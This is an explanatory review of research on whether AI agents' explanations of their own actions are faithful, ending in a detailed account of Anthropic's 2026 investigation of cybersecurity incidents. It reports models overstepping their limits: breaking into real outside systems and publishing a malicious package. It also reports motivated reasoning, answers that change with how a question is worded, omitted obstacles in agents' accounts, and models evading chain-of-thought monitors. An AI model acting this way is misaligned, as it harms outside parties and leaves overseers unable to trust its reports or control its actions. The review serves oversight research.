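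Teofili and colleagues then asked each model how it had calculated its scores. ChatGPT-5 usually supplied equations and said it had used LIME, a published method that alters the input many times and fits a simple formula to the results. It couldn't have, because LIME requires many separate runs of the model. In some replies ChatGPT-5 admitted that its numbers were "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb similar to LIME but said it had not run the full method. Llama's account changed from one record to the next. The sample was only 20 replies per model, but the equations illustrate how technical detail can make an explanation more plausible without making it more faithful.

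The researchers did find a use for self-explanations in their hybrid method, ELLMER, which asks the model which fields mattered and tests those first. Its results came close to those of the full experimental methods, with a tenth to a hundredth as many tokens. The shop could likewise use the agent's stated reason to decide which texts to replay first. But if it tested only the texts the agent named, it would check the policy page and miss the ratings note.

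### Descriptions of typical behaviour

An overseer might also ask an agent about its habits, such as whether it usually checks with the user before acting. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHABIT*, compared agents' descriptions of their habits with what they did. They ran 18 models three times each on 86 everyday tasks, and another model classified every run on 23 aspects of behaviour, such as when the agent asked questions and how it handled conflicting requirements. Fourteen of the models also answered a multiple-choice question about their typical behaviour on each aspect, and they answered each question ten times with the options shuffled.

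The most frequent answer matched the most common observed behaviour 50.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 33.3 percent for random guessing. GPT-5.6 Terra did best, at 69.6 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 56.5 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 34.8 percent. Some mismatches may be errors by the model that classified the runs, which agreed with the human majority in 83.5 percent of the cases checked. But random guessing is also a low baseline, because the models behaved fairly similarly to one another and a guess based on how agents generally behave would probably beat 33.3 percent too.

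Even a correct description of an agent's habit wouldn't explain a particular action. If the support agent accurately reports that it rarely asks for approval, the shop learns what to expect but not which texts led to this refund.

### Asking whether a change would have mattered

Very few studies ask an agent about its own tool calls and then check the answers by intervention. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but only about 9 percent of the transcripts in its main collection came from agents, and the rest were ordinary conversations with chatbots.

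The CHIVE procedure starts from behaviour nobody planted. It runs a model 30 times on each prompt, and an investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for something unexpected in the responses. The investigator then makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each one. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Gemma 3 27B misstated what a short piece of code did. Changing the names "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30.

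In another case, the model invented a file name for a tool call. The investigator traced this to an instruction to reply with "NO other text". Without that instruction, the model pointed out that the file was missing. A person reading the log would probably have blamed carelessness rather than a formatting rule.

Karvonen and colleagues use these experiments to ask a model questions with known answers. They show the model its own transcript and ask whether a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. The correct answer is yes if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it changed it by at most 15. The questions are hard because the investigator tried only edits that seemed promising.

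Training on the results made Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B considerably better at these questions, even for conversations from a different source. But they were still only about as good as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the transcript and had no special access to either model. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about each other. Each model learned to predict the other as well as the other learned to predict itself, so there was no sign that either had privileged access to itself.

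Mayne and colleagues concluded the opposite after comparing models' explanations of themselves with explanations by outside models, but the advantage they found for self-explanation was small. Karvonen and colleagues ran their comparison on only two small models. Both results suggest that an outsider with the same text could work out most of what a model can report about its reasons. The shop should therefore treat the agent's answer the next day as an informed guess about the log, perhaps slightly better than another model's.

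Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three kinds of tool that describe what a model's activations represent, but none helped it predict the effects of edits. The descriptions usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour. But when the researchers checked one of the tools, its descriptions explicitly connected the two for only 0.6 percent of the edits that mattered.

An outside model has a better chance of giving a faithful explanation if it can run experiments. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) counts a claim in such a model's report as faithful if the claim matches the result of running the original model on an edited situation. Edits that are impossible or change several things at once count as inconclusive. By this standard, an outside model could give the shop a faithful account of the refund without any insight into the agent, if it reported the replays accurately.

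### Training models to give their real reasons

Cheah and colleagues turned the insertion test into a training reward. A model earned the reward by mentioning an inserted word or phrase if it had changed the decision and leaving it out if it hadn't. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, the correlation between an insertion's influence on the decision and the model's mention of it rose from near zero to as much as 0.664. It reached 0.691 on a set of questions held out of training.

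They also taught the models to answer a yes-or-no question about whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models learned this about equally well, but when asked to explain a decision, they still did not mention the insertions they could identify as influential. An agent that leaves the ratings note out of its explanation might therefore answer correctly when asked about it directly.

Training on one kind of influence transferred poorly to another. A model trained on random insertions improved only a little, or not at all, at disclosing the effect of a user's opinion. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained a model to write reasoning that helps another model predict the first model's answers to altered questions. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this produced a gain of 35 percentage points with planted hints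 but only 2 points on more general questions. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write full explanations, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

The reward that Cheah and colleagues used also has the same problem with redundant reasons as the Phi-CCT. It would teach the support agent to leave out the ratings note whenever the policy page was enough by itself, which is when the shop most needs a complete account.

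OpenAI has tried asking a model to admit faults instead of giving reasons. Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answer with a separate report on whether it had complied with its instructions. The reward for the report depended only on its honesty and had no effect on the reward for the answer, so the model had nothing to gain by hiding faults in the report. It often admitted there to faults it had concealed in the answer. A confession like this could alert the shop that the agent had paid $80 without approval. It wouldn't necessarily explain why, because a model can recognise that it broke a rule by comparing the rule with the log.

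Omissions remain a problem in current models. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. An agent's account that leaves out a missing file can mislead the reader even if every sentence in it is true, because the missing file may be the reason the agent did something else.

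### Whether the reasoning text drives the action

Reasoning text differs from the other accounts because the agent may act on it. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested this by giving agents reasoning from a different history. The agents had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. They occasionally received a message that a file's lock had changed, but not whether the file was now locked, so they had to work that out from earlier events.

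Qwen3-8B tried to move or delete a locked file in about 2 percent of its attempts when it wrote some reasoning before each command, and in 22.8 percent when it didn't. Filler text of the same length didn't help, so the benefit came from the content of the reasoning.

The researchers then made pairs of histories that were identical except that one file was locked in one and unlocked in the other. They had Qwen3-8B write its reasoning for each history, swapped the two texts, and counted how often it moved the file in 114 pairs:

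| | Reasoning written for the locked file | Reasoning written for the unlocked file |
|---|---|---|
| File is locked | 0 | 43 |
| File is unlocked | 2 at most | 45 |

The agent's action depended almost entirely on the reasoning, even when the history in the same context contradicted it. Changing only the statements about the lock changed the action in just one pair, so the agent seems to have followed the conclusion and plan in the reasoning.

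A harder version, in which the lock had changed since the start, gave the same result for Qwen3-8B, which moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs with the swapped reasoning and in 4 with its own. Swapping the reasoning had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B in this version (12 of 303 pairs against 7). Both are small models doing a simple task, and the difference between them is a reason not to assume that every agent follows its written reasoning.

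Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, ran a similar test with gpt-oss-20b, which navigated a small grid with walls, a key and a door. They combined the description of one situation with part of the reasoning from another, then forced the model to choose a move. It gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made in the situation described. Adding one sentence in favour of the model's second choice changed its decision every time when its confidence had been below 70 percent, and 62.5 percent of the time when it had been at least 95 percent.

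They also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move immediately. Its choice typically stopped changing about halfway through the text. In all but one of 753 decisions, this happened before the model committed to a move in the text, typically 523 tokens before. The researchers could identify that moment only in hindsight, which makes the lead look somewhat more decisive than it was. Still, a sentence such as "so I should go left" usually came after the model had begun to favour going left.

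This is consistent with the results with borrowed reasoning, because the text written so far can shape the preference before a later sentence announces the decision. In the shop's case, step 4 might record a choice the agent had already made during earlier reasoning.

An agent may describe its situation correctly but not act on that description. In three examples from Okcu and colleagues, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. It gave these reports in answer to separate questions, not in its reasoning, so the examples are evidence against relying on later answers in particular.

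### How a text can drive an action and hide its cause

As Siegel and colleagues' two senses of faithfulness imply, the refund can depend on step 4 even if that sentence leaves out what produced it. The chain has two links:

```
ratings note ---> "the order is late and policy allows a refund" ---> refund
```

Swapping the reasoning tests whether it affects the action. If the agent gives refunds when it has this sentence and not when it has a different one, the sentence drives the action. But because the experimenter supplies the sentence, the test can't show whether the note led the agent to write the original one. Testing that requires removing the note and letting the agent write its reasoning afresh.

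A model can generate text without mentioning everything that affected its choice of words. The note can make a sentence in favour of a refund more likely, and the model can complete that sentence by citing the policy, the most natural justification in its context. In a real example, reasoning that Macar and colleagues copied between prompts led a model to a hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Karvonen and colleagues ran CHIVE on models that reason before answering and found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible reasoning.

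Several tests of agents' reasoning cover only the right-hand link. *Project Ariadne* (2026) alters individual reasoning steps and gives the agent a score of

φ = 1 − S(a, a′)

where S is the similarity in meaning between the original answer a and the new answer a′. An agent that gives the same answer despite contradictory reasoning gets a low score. However, an agent that notices the altered step and corrects it would also score low, although that is what its operator would want. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) makes the check more exact by having the model pass an intermediate result, such as a list of true and false values, to a tool. The experimenters change the list and see whether the tool call contains the new version. An agent could pass either test with reasoning that leaves out its main influence.

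Checking the logic of the text doesn't expose the omission either. In *Verify Before You Commit*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call a reasoning step faithful if the available evidence supports it, which isn't how the word is used here. Their software checks for unsupported assumptions, contradictions and similar faults before an agent acts. It might flag the policy page as out of date, but nothing would prompt it to look for the ratings note, because the argument in step 4 doesn't use it.

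A model's chain of thought may also become less informative if models learn to control what they write in it. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model could evade monitors that read its chain of thought. Most of the evidence came from tests that instructed the model to do so. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

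### Scoring the refund agent's reason

The shop can now compare the sentence in step 4 with its replays. In each replay, the agent writes its reasoning again. The counts for the page and the note come from the earlier experiment, and the count for the delivery date is a new invented result.

| What step 4 says or omits | Change to the record | Refunds in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| (For comparison) | None | 18 |
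| "The order is late" | Delivery date changed to on time | 3 |
| "Policy allows a refund" | Policy page removed | 16 |
| Nothing about the ratings | Ratings note removed | 14 |
| | Page and note both removed | 2 |

The agent was right to cite the delay, since it rarely pays when the order is on time. It was also right to cite the policy page, although the page's effect shows up only when the note is removed too. But it left out the note, which the replays suggest was about as important as the page. Its explanation is therefore partly faithful, but it would lead the shop to the wrong fix, taking down only the page.

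To test whether the agent acted on the sentence, the shop could take the reasoning from a run in which the agent only gave a delivery date and insert it into the full record. If refunds fell from 18 to 1, the reasoning text would clearly be causing the refunds. The shop would then have good reason to monitor that text, but it would be no closer to discovering the ratings note.

The sentence also doesn't mention approval. This omission is probably accurate, since removing the approval rule had little or no effect on what the agent did. If the shop asks the next day why the agent didn't seek approval, the agent may well answer that it considered the rule and decided the policy page took priority. Nothing in the recorded run supports that answer, although it would sound more responsible than not mentioning approval at all.

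It is better to ask the agent whether a specific change would have made a difference, because the shop can check the answer. The choice of change matters, though. Removing the note alone lowers the refund rate by 20 percentage points, which falls between Karvonen and colleagues' thresholds for a clear "no" and a clear "yes". Removing both texts lowers it by 80 points. If the agent says it would have refunded the kettle without either text because the order was late, the 2 refunds in 20 runs without them are strong evidence that it's wrong.

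## One investigation that used every method: Anthropic's 2026 incidents

The refund replays are invented, but Anthropic has run real replays to explain the behaviour of its own models. In cybersecurity tests during 2026, several Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' computer systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The models kept going for hours, although much of what they saw suggested that the systems were real.

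The right fix depends on the cause. If a model was honestly mistaken about where it was, sealing the tests properly and giving clearer instructions would prevent most of the harm. If it would have continued even knowing where it was, Anthropic also has to change how it trains the model.

### The July answer and its withdrawal

Anthropic at first blamed the incidents mostly on a mistake. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, explains that Claude believed the real systems were part of the exercise because its instructions ruled out internet access, and calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The evidence for this belief was the models' reasoning text, which regularly described the internet as simulated. In the same paper, however, Anthropic criticised one model, Claude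 Mythos 5, for how far it went, regardless of what it believed.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two faults in the models themselves, motivated reasoning and recklessness. It did not settle whether the models had realized they were on the real internet or whether they had knowingly ignored the signs.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, withdrew the July explanation. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

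In the September investigation, the researchers read the models' reasoning text, questioned the models at points along their runs, replayed edited versions of the record, and examined the models' activations. They were most concerned about Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it. That run had almost 1,900 actions and two compactions.

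### What the reasoning text contained

At action 81, Mythos 5 noticed a defence against automated sign-ups and wrote that it "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and not acceptable, but then became fairly confident that the internet was simulated. According to Anthropic's July account, the model concluded this because it didn't recognise the genuine organisations vouching for the websites' security, and because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026.

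Mythos 5 never tested the conclusion systematically. When outside machines installed its package, it assumed they were scripted parts of the exercise. In five places it wrote that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated, but it never wrote this when it was considering a harmful step.

All this could still be an honest mistake. To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed each tool result from the run on its own to a separate copy of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be real. In its reasoning text during the run, Mythos 5 clearly treated about 1 percent as real (three cases), described 72 percent as simulated and did not address the question for the other 27 percent.

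Anthropic concludes that the context biased the model's interpretation. That is probably right, but the two situations differed in other ways. The copies had to answer a question that the model could ignore during the run, which may explain some of the 27 percent. They also hadn't read the instructions, which falsely said that there was no internet access. A model that trusted those instructions had some reason to discount a realistic website. Showing the copies each result together with the original instructions would help separate the effect of the false statement from that of what the model had already done.

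Reading the agent's reasoning isn't enough to tell an honest mistake from a rationalisation, because both could produce the same sentences. The reasoning also led a monitoring model that Anthropic tested on the record to wrongly treat the environment as a simulation.

### Questions in the middle of the run

For the second method, the researchers cut off the record at many points, added a message from a person and sampled the model's reply. The model answers from the context it had when it was about to act, which avoids one problem with asking an agent the next day.

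Investigators asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to the upload, at about action 70, it acknowledged the possibility in around 88 percent of replies. By action 250 the rate had fallen to about 15 percent. After the first compaction, at about action 870, the rate dropped to almost zero and stayed there while the model published the package. After the second compaction it rose to about 40 percent, then settled at around 30 percent.

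The fall is hard to explain as a response to evidence, because there were more and more signs that the internet was real. The jump after the second compaction suggests that the answers depended partly on how the summary described the situation.

The early peak fits poorly with the July explanation. Anthropic takes it as a sign that Mythos 5 knowingly did something that might be harmful. But a direct question can prompt a thought the model would not otherwise have had. The peak shows what the model could conclude when asked. Action 82 is better evidence that it considered the danger unprompted.

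The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13 percent of replies to an ordinary question, and in 27 percent when the question was described as a private note that the operators would not see. Anthropic suggests that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with people, but the word "private" may instead prompt a confession. Either way, an overseer can't treat the 13 percent as a plain report of what the model believed. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm slightly less often right after dangerous actions than after harmless ones (13 percent against 17), but that difference is too small to support much of a conclusion.

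When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56 percent of cases it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly a simulation. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 percent. In one exchange it first estimated a 5 percent chance that its target was real. After the researchers questioned it, it called this figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2 percent. It had seen no new evidence, and the lower figure made it easier to justify continuing.

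Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, was easier to persuade. In 75 percent of replies, it said it had permission to access the company's system. When the researchers then asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the permission did not. An overseer who asked only the first question would have got the opposite impression. Anthropic lists this sensitivity to wording as the method's main weakness.

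### Replays with edited evidence

For the third method, the researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from two points, action 58, when it was exploring what it could reach, and action 67, when it was about to commit to the upload. They edited the text just before each point to add signs that the internet was either real or simulated. The model then continued for five turns, with another Claude model making up the tool results. These are the approximate results at action 67:

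| Signs added to the record | Model says the target may be real | Model acts outside the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 45% |
| Signs that it is real | 88% | 45% |
| Signs that it is simulated | Almost never | 45% |

At action 58, the rate of such actions was higher, between 74 and 89 percent, but the added signs again made no significant difference. If Mythos 5 acted because it was confident that nothing was real, weakening that confidence should have made it act less often. It didn't, so the July explanation can't fully explain why it acted.

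Another edit shows that the belief still played a part. When the researchers added a line stating that the system was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never continued with the original upload plan. In 22 percent of replays, it looked for a simulated way to carry out the upload instead. "It thought this was a simulation" is therefore an incomplete explanation, because the mere possibility of a simulation seems to have been enough for Mythos 5 to proceed, even without good evidence for one.

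The researchers also added a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. How well it worked depended on how recent it was:

| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects that it also biased how the model interpreted new evidence. This would mean the model continued largely because it was already doing so. But the figures would also fit a model that simply gives more weight to its latest message. Replacing the model's own actions after the reminder with neutral text would help distinguish these explanations. The original instructions had not said which systems were in scope, so Mythos 5 was not ignoring a limit it had been given.

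The replays supported the reason Opus 4.7 gave in its reasoning text, which was that the company was real but part of the exercise. In unedited replays, the model took some action against the company's system about 69 percent of the time. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years barely changed the rate (67 percent). A banner on the system saying that access was not permitted reduced it to 23 percent, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. So the model's assumption that it had permission helped drive the attack. The assumption was poor, and the model questioned it in only 1.5 percent of replays of key moments.

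These experiments could not restore the internet as it was during the incidents, and the invented tool results may have led to behaviour that real results would not have. The replays also began with the model's earlier actions in the context, so some of the bad behaviour may have carried over from those actions.

To avoid that second problem, Anthropic also ran complete simulations of a similar test. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In its reasoning during each harmful run, Mythos 5 treated either the whole environment or the people in it as fake. That is correct in a simulation, so these runs can't show whether the model would have ignored evidence of a real target.

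Researchers outside Anthropic found a similar gap between Mythos 5's answers and its actions. In a separate incident in July, the model attempted an attack on real people during a UK AISI test that deliberately allowed internet access. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated that test in simulation. The model frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. The model also gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently.

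### Reading the activations

The fourth method is to look inside the model for signs that its words don't match what it is representing. Anthropic used two tools. A natural language autoencoder turns the activations at one point in the text into a paragraph describing what they seem to represent. The template lens scores how similar the activations are to the average activations that come before a particular word in a large collection of text.

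The researchers used the template lens to look for words such as "probably" and "perhaps". Where Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, it wrote no such words, but the lens found signs of them at 11.6 percent of positions, compared with 8.2 percent in similar control text. The autoencoder gave a similar hint. Of 234 actions whose reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated, 44 (19 percent) had descriptions indicating that it was real. At one point the model wrote about a simulated payment page, while the autoencoder's description was of a real one that had loaded.

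That could mean Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express. But a model can represent that a page looks real without believing that it is, just as a reader can notice realistic details in a novel. The tools read the activations without changing them, so they can't show whether any such doubt affected the next action. The 19 percent is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the autoencoder describes things as real when the model has no such doubts.

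The researchers also applied the autoencoder to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. For 103 of them (4 percent), the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly suggested rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that these phrases might only describe the text, because the model was writing an argument that its environment was a simulation.

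Autoencoders can also produce false output, and the template lens measures only single words. Anthropic considers the results inconclusive by themselves but gives them some weight because they agree with the follow-up answers, which seems about right. The activation readings give some reason to doubt that Mythos 5 was sincere, but the case against the July explanation would be nearly as strong without them.

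### The model that stopped

An internal research model, which Anthropic has not released, broke into an unrelated system after its intended target shut down partway through the test. It later recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped. In its July account, Anthropic found this encouraging and wrote that it fitted a pattern of more advanced models responding more appropriately, although it said more testing was needed.

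The September replays made the stop look lucky. The researchers restarted the run from the point where the model had recognised the company and let it take up to ten more actions. It backed off in only 5.5 percent of replays. They then tried several edits:

| Change to the record | Model backed off within ten actions |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company's details changed to look fictitious | 0% |
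| Neutral text added to the model's reasoning | 14% |
| Reasoning made to say the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning made to say the situation is real | 100% |

The model's stated reason for stopping is fairly well supported. The model never stopped when the company looked fictitious, and it always stopped when its reasoning began with a clear statement that the situation was real. Neutral text had a much smaller effect on how often it stopped. The stated reason doesn't explain why the model stopped this time, when it usually continued despite the same evidence. Chance may account for much of that difference.

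Even if the model was unlikely to stop within any ten actions, it could still be likely to stop over a longer run. If it had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every block of ten actions, the chance that it would keep going through *n* blocks would be 0.945ⁿ, which falls to one half after about 12 blocks, or 120 actions. But its decisions may not be independent, since a model that has just explained away the evidence may be more likely to do so again. Anthropic says it does not know which case is closer to the truth, and that the model might have continued indefinitely if its decisions were not independent.

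The internal model had also tried harder than Mythos 5 to find out where it was. It wrote around 50,000 tokens of reasoning while testing whether the internet was real, and concluded that the internet was a complete replica. It took 31 percent of the evidence as a sign that the internet was real, compared with 66 percent when a separate copy of the model judged each item in isolation. In replays of this testing period, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75 percent of the time.

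When the researchers suggested that its reasoning had been biased, the internal model agreed at least partly in every reply and fully in 60 percent of them. Anthropic contrasts this with Mythos 5, which was less willing to admit bias. But the question described the bias before asking about it, so a model inclined to agree with people might have admitted bias even if there was none. The comparison between 31 and 66 percent is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the model's admission.

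Another experiment suggests that the internal model kept looking for targets partly because nobody had given it an approved way to stop. The researchers changed its instructions so that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. It then gave up in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target had shut down. When they restarted it from a later point, where it was deliberating about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40 percent of replays.

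The earliest incident supports the same conclusion. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but another configuration mistake prevented the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times, and in between it broke into an outside system. Anthropic has studied this case less thoroughly than the others.

### Causes in training

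Besides editing what a model read, Anthropic gave the same record to different models. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 committed to the upload, Mythos 5 declined to go ahead on the next turn about 23 percent of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85 percent, and Opus 5 every time. Because the text was the same, some of the difference must come from the models. However, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 may have declined more often partly because another model had started the plan. The higher rates also did not hold on every record. Opus 5 almost never declined when it continued the internal model's record from the point where that model began to attack neighbouring systems.

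Anthropic then looked at training and found no single cause, but it identified one decision that it now calls a mistake. While developing Mythos 5, it trained one version with exercises that taught the model to respect boundaries, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only for accepting failure, and another version without them. Staff found the second version much more usable, and the safety tests showed only a small difference, so Anthropic released that one. It now says that leaving out the exercises probably made Mythos 5 less well behaved than newer models.

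To test the effect, the researchers took a copy of the model from partway through training and trained it with a larger set of these exercises. They scored biased reasoning in simulated scenarios from 1 (best) to 10. The partly trained model averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version with more exercises about 2.8. This intervention on training supports the view that such exercises reduce biased reasoning. It doesn't show that the released model would have stopped before uploading the package if Anthropic had kept the original exercises, which were fewer and less developed.

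### Which evidence Anthropic trusts, and the outside check

After these experiments, Anthropic says that in practice it trusts reasoning text and follow-up answers most, because they are "the methods researchers have the most experience interpreting". This is surprising, because Anthropic had just withdrawn an explanation based on reasoning text. Experience helps researchers notice when an answer is evasive or a question is leading, but it doesn't make the model's account more accurate.

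The remark is more reasonable as a warning about the newer methods. Replays are sensitive to how researchers set them up. Models also graded most of the outputs, and people could not check them all. But Anthropic says a grader that is too strict or too lenient matters less when a replay compares two versions of the record, since the same grader scores both. The follow-up answers were likewise most informative when the researchers varied the question and compared the replies, which showed what changed the model's account.

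Anthropic was investigating its own models, so an outside check matters. In September it announced that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had agreed to investigate all four incidents. Anthropic promised METR wide access to records and allowed its employees to share confidential information. The agreement's initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend.

METR had not published its findings by early December 2026. It has published other work on Anthropic that is easy to confuse with this investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the risk report, which dates from August. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic has released the record of the Mythos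 5 run, so anyone can read the reasoning text, but checking the activation readings requires access to the model's internals.

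## What these explanations add to oversight

Nearly six weeks passed between Anthropic's first explanation of its cybersecurity incidents and the one that replaced it. Most companies can't study their agents' runs that closely, and they want explanations for more ordinary purposes, such as fixing a failed run, stopping a bad action before it happens, or catching up on what an agent did overnight. Researchers have tested explanations for each of these purposes, and explanations that work well for one don't necessarily work well for another.

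### Finding the step that went wrong

A common test gives a model the log of a failed run and asks which step caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, a set of failed runs by groups of cooperating agents, labeled with the agent and the step at fault. Models identified 53.5 percent of the responsible agents but only 14.2 percent of the steps. They found the step more often when they read the log one step at a time, but the agent more often when they read the whole log at once.

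Later methods have scored higher on Who&When. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a successor benchmark, Who&When Pro, which has harder and longer runs but still scores answers against labels.

A high score against labels may not mean much. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) collected failed runs by an agent that served simulated airline and retail customers. A rule that always named the last step, without reading anything, matched the label 67 to 96 percent of the time. Canale and Soulis cite this as a result about existing benchmarks generally, but it comes from Naagarajan and Streif's own data. On some other data, several published systems clearly beat the best rule of this kind.

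The last-step rule did so well because of how the failures were labeled. In most of them, the agent gave up while the customer's goal was still within reach. No single step had ruined the run, so by convention the label went to the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. Replay confirmed a decisive step, after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result, in only 66 of 596 failures (11 percent). On those, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

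Naagarajan and Streif recommend subtracting the accuracy of the best rule that ignores the run's content from the method's accuracy. If a method is right 80 percent of the time and such a rule is right 75 percent of the time, the method scores 5 points. That would make the scores less inflated, but asking for the decisive step may still be the wrong question in the other 89 percent of these failures. The missing approval in the kettle case is similar, since the agent's failure to ask didn't happen at any particular step in the log.

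### Testing a diagnosis by using it

Canale and Soulis avoid labels altogether. In their benchmark, a diagnosing model reads a failed run, picks one step and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the run to just before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue, five times in all. It then does the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo. The score is

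causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

If the agent succeeds in four of five runs with the replacement and one of five with the placebo, the diagnosis scores 60 points. The placebo matters because agents often recover by themselves. When the software restarted runs from random steps and changed nothing, the agent succeeded 27.7 percent of the time.

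The tasks take place in a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents handle late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. The diagnosing model can't coach the agent, because the software removes or shortens free text in the replacement action. Before each test, the software repeats the recorded steps and checks that every result matches the original exactly. This largely provides the check on restored runs that Pakhomov and Nijkamp asked for.

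Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures, which averaged 66 steps. Grok 4.7 scored highest, with 51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, with 32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, so the test does not reliably rank the models. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning effort, at which Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 47.4. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

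Always choosing the last step works badly here. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it could choose any step and 28.1 when it had to choose the last one. Agreement with other models was also a poor guide to how well a model repaired runs. GPT-6 Astra picked the most popular step 87 percent of the time, more often than any other model, but ranked eighth at repairing runs.

One failed run shows why labels can mislead. The agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and its email to the customer was incomplete. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of its five attempts. Two others had the agent look up another order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three of five. Scoring against a label would have counted only one of these steps as correct. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a refund at step 42, and the agent then failed every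 time, although it had succeeded in three of five attempts with its original action.

As with CausalFlow's corrections, a repair that works may not address the original cause. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Correcting either step could rescue the run. The diagnosing model also writes a few sentences about what went wrong, but these don't affect its score, so it could give a false explanation and still get full marks.

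The test also covers only repeated failures. The agent had to fail at least two of three fresh attempts and keep failing in most restarts. A refund that the agent makes once in fifty similar cases would not qualify.

A repair that works for one agent may not work for another. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) compared ways of choosing between possible repairs to failed runs. In a simulated household, they chose repairs for an agent using Qwen2.5-7B by continuing the run five times from each repair, with either the same model or the larger Qwen2.5-14B. The agent's success rate rose by 25 percentage points less when the larger model ran the continuations. Even 20 continuations by the larger model led to no better choices than two by the agent's own model.

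Using a newer version of the same agent gave even worse results. When Liao and Liang trained the agent further and used the new version to choose repairs for the old one, the loss was 55 to 60 points. If the shop had upgraded its model since the kettle refund, replays with the new model could therefore point to the wrong cause.

They also asked a model to choose repairs by reading the log. On household failures selected because some repair was known to help, its choices were worth 53 points less than choices based on the agent's own continuations. Much of the gap arose because the log didn't show what was inside closed containers, but the model's choices were still worth 19 points less after they gave it that information.

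### Acting before the harm

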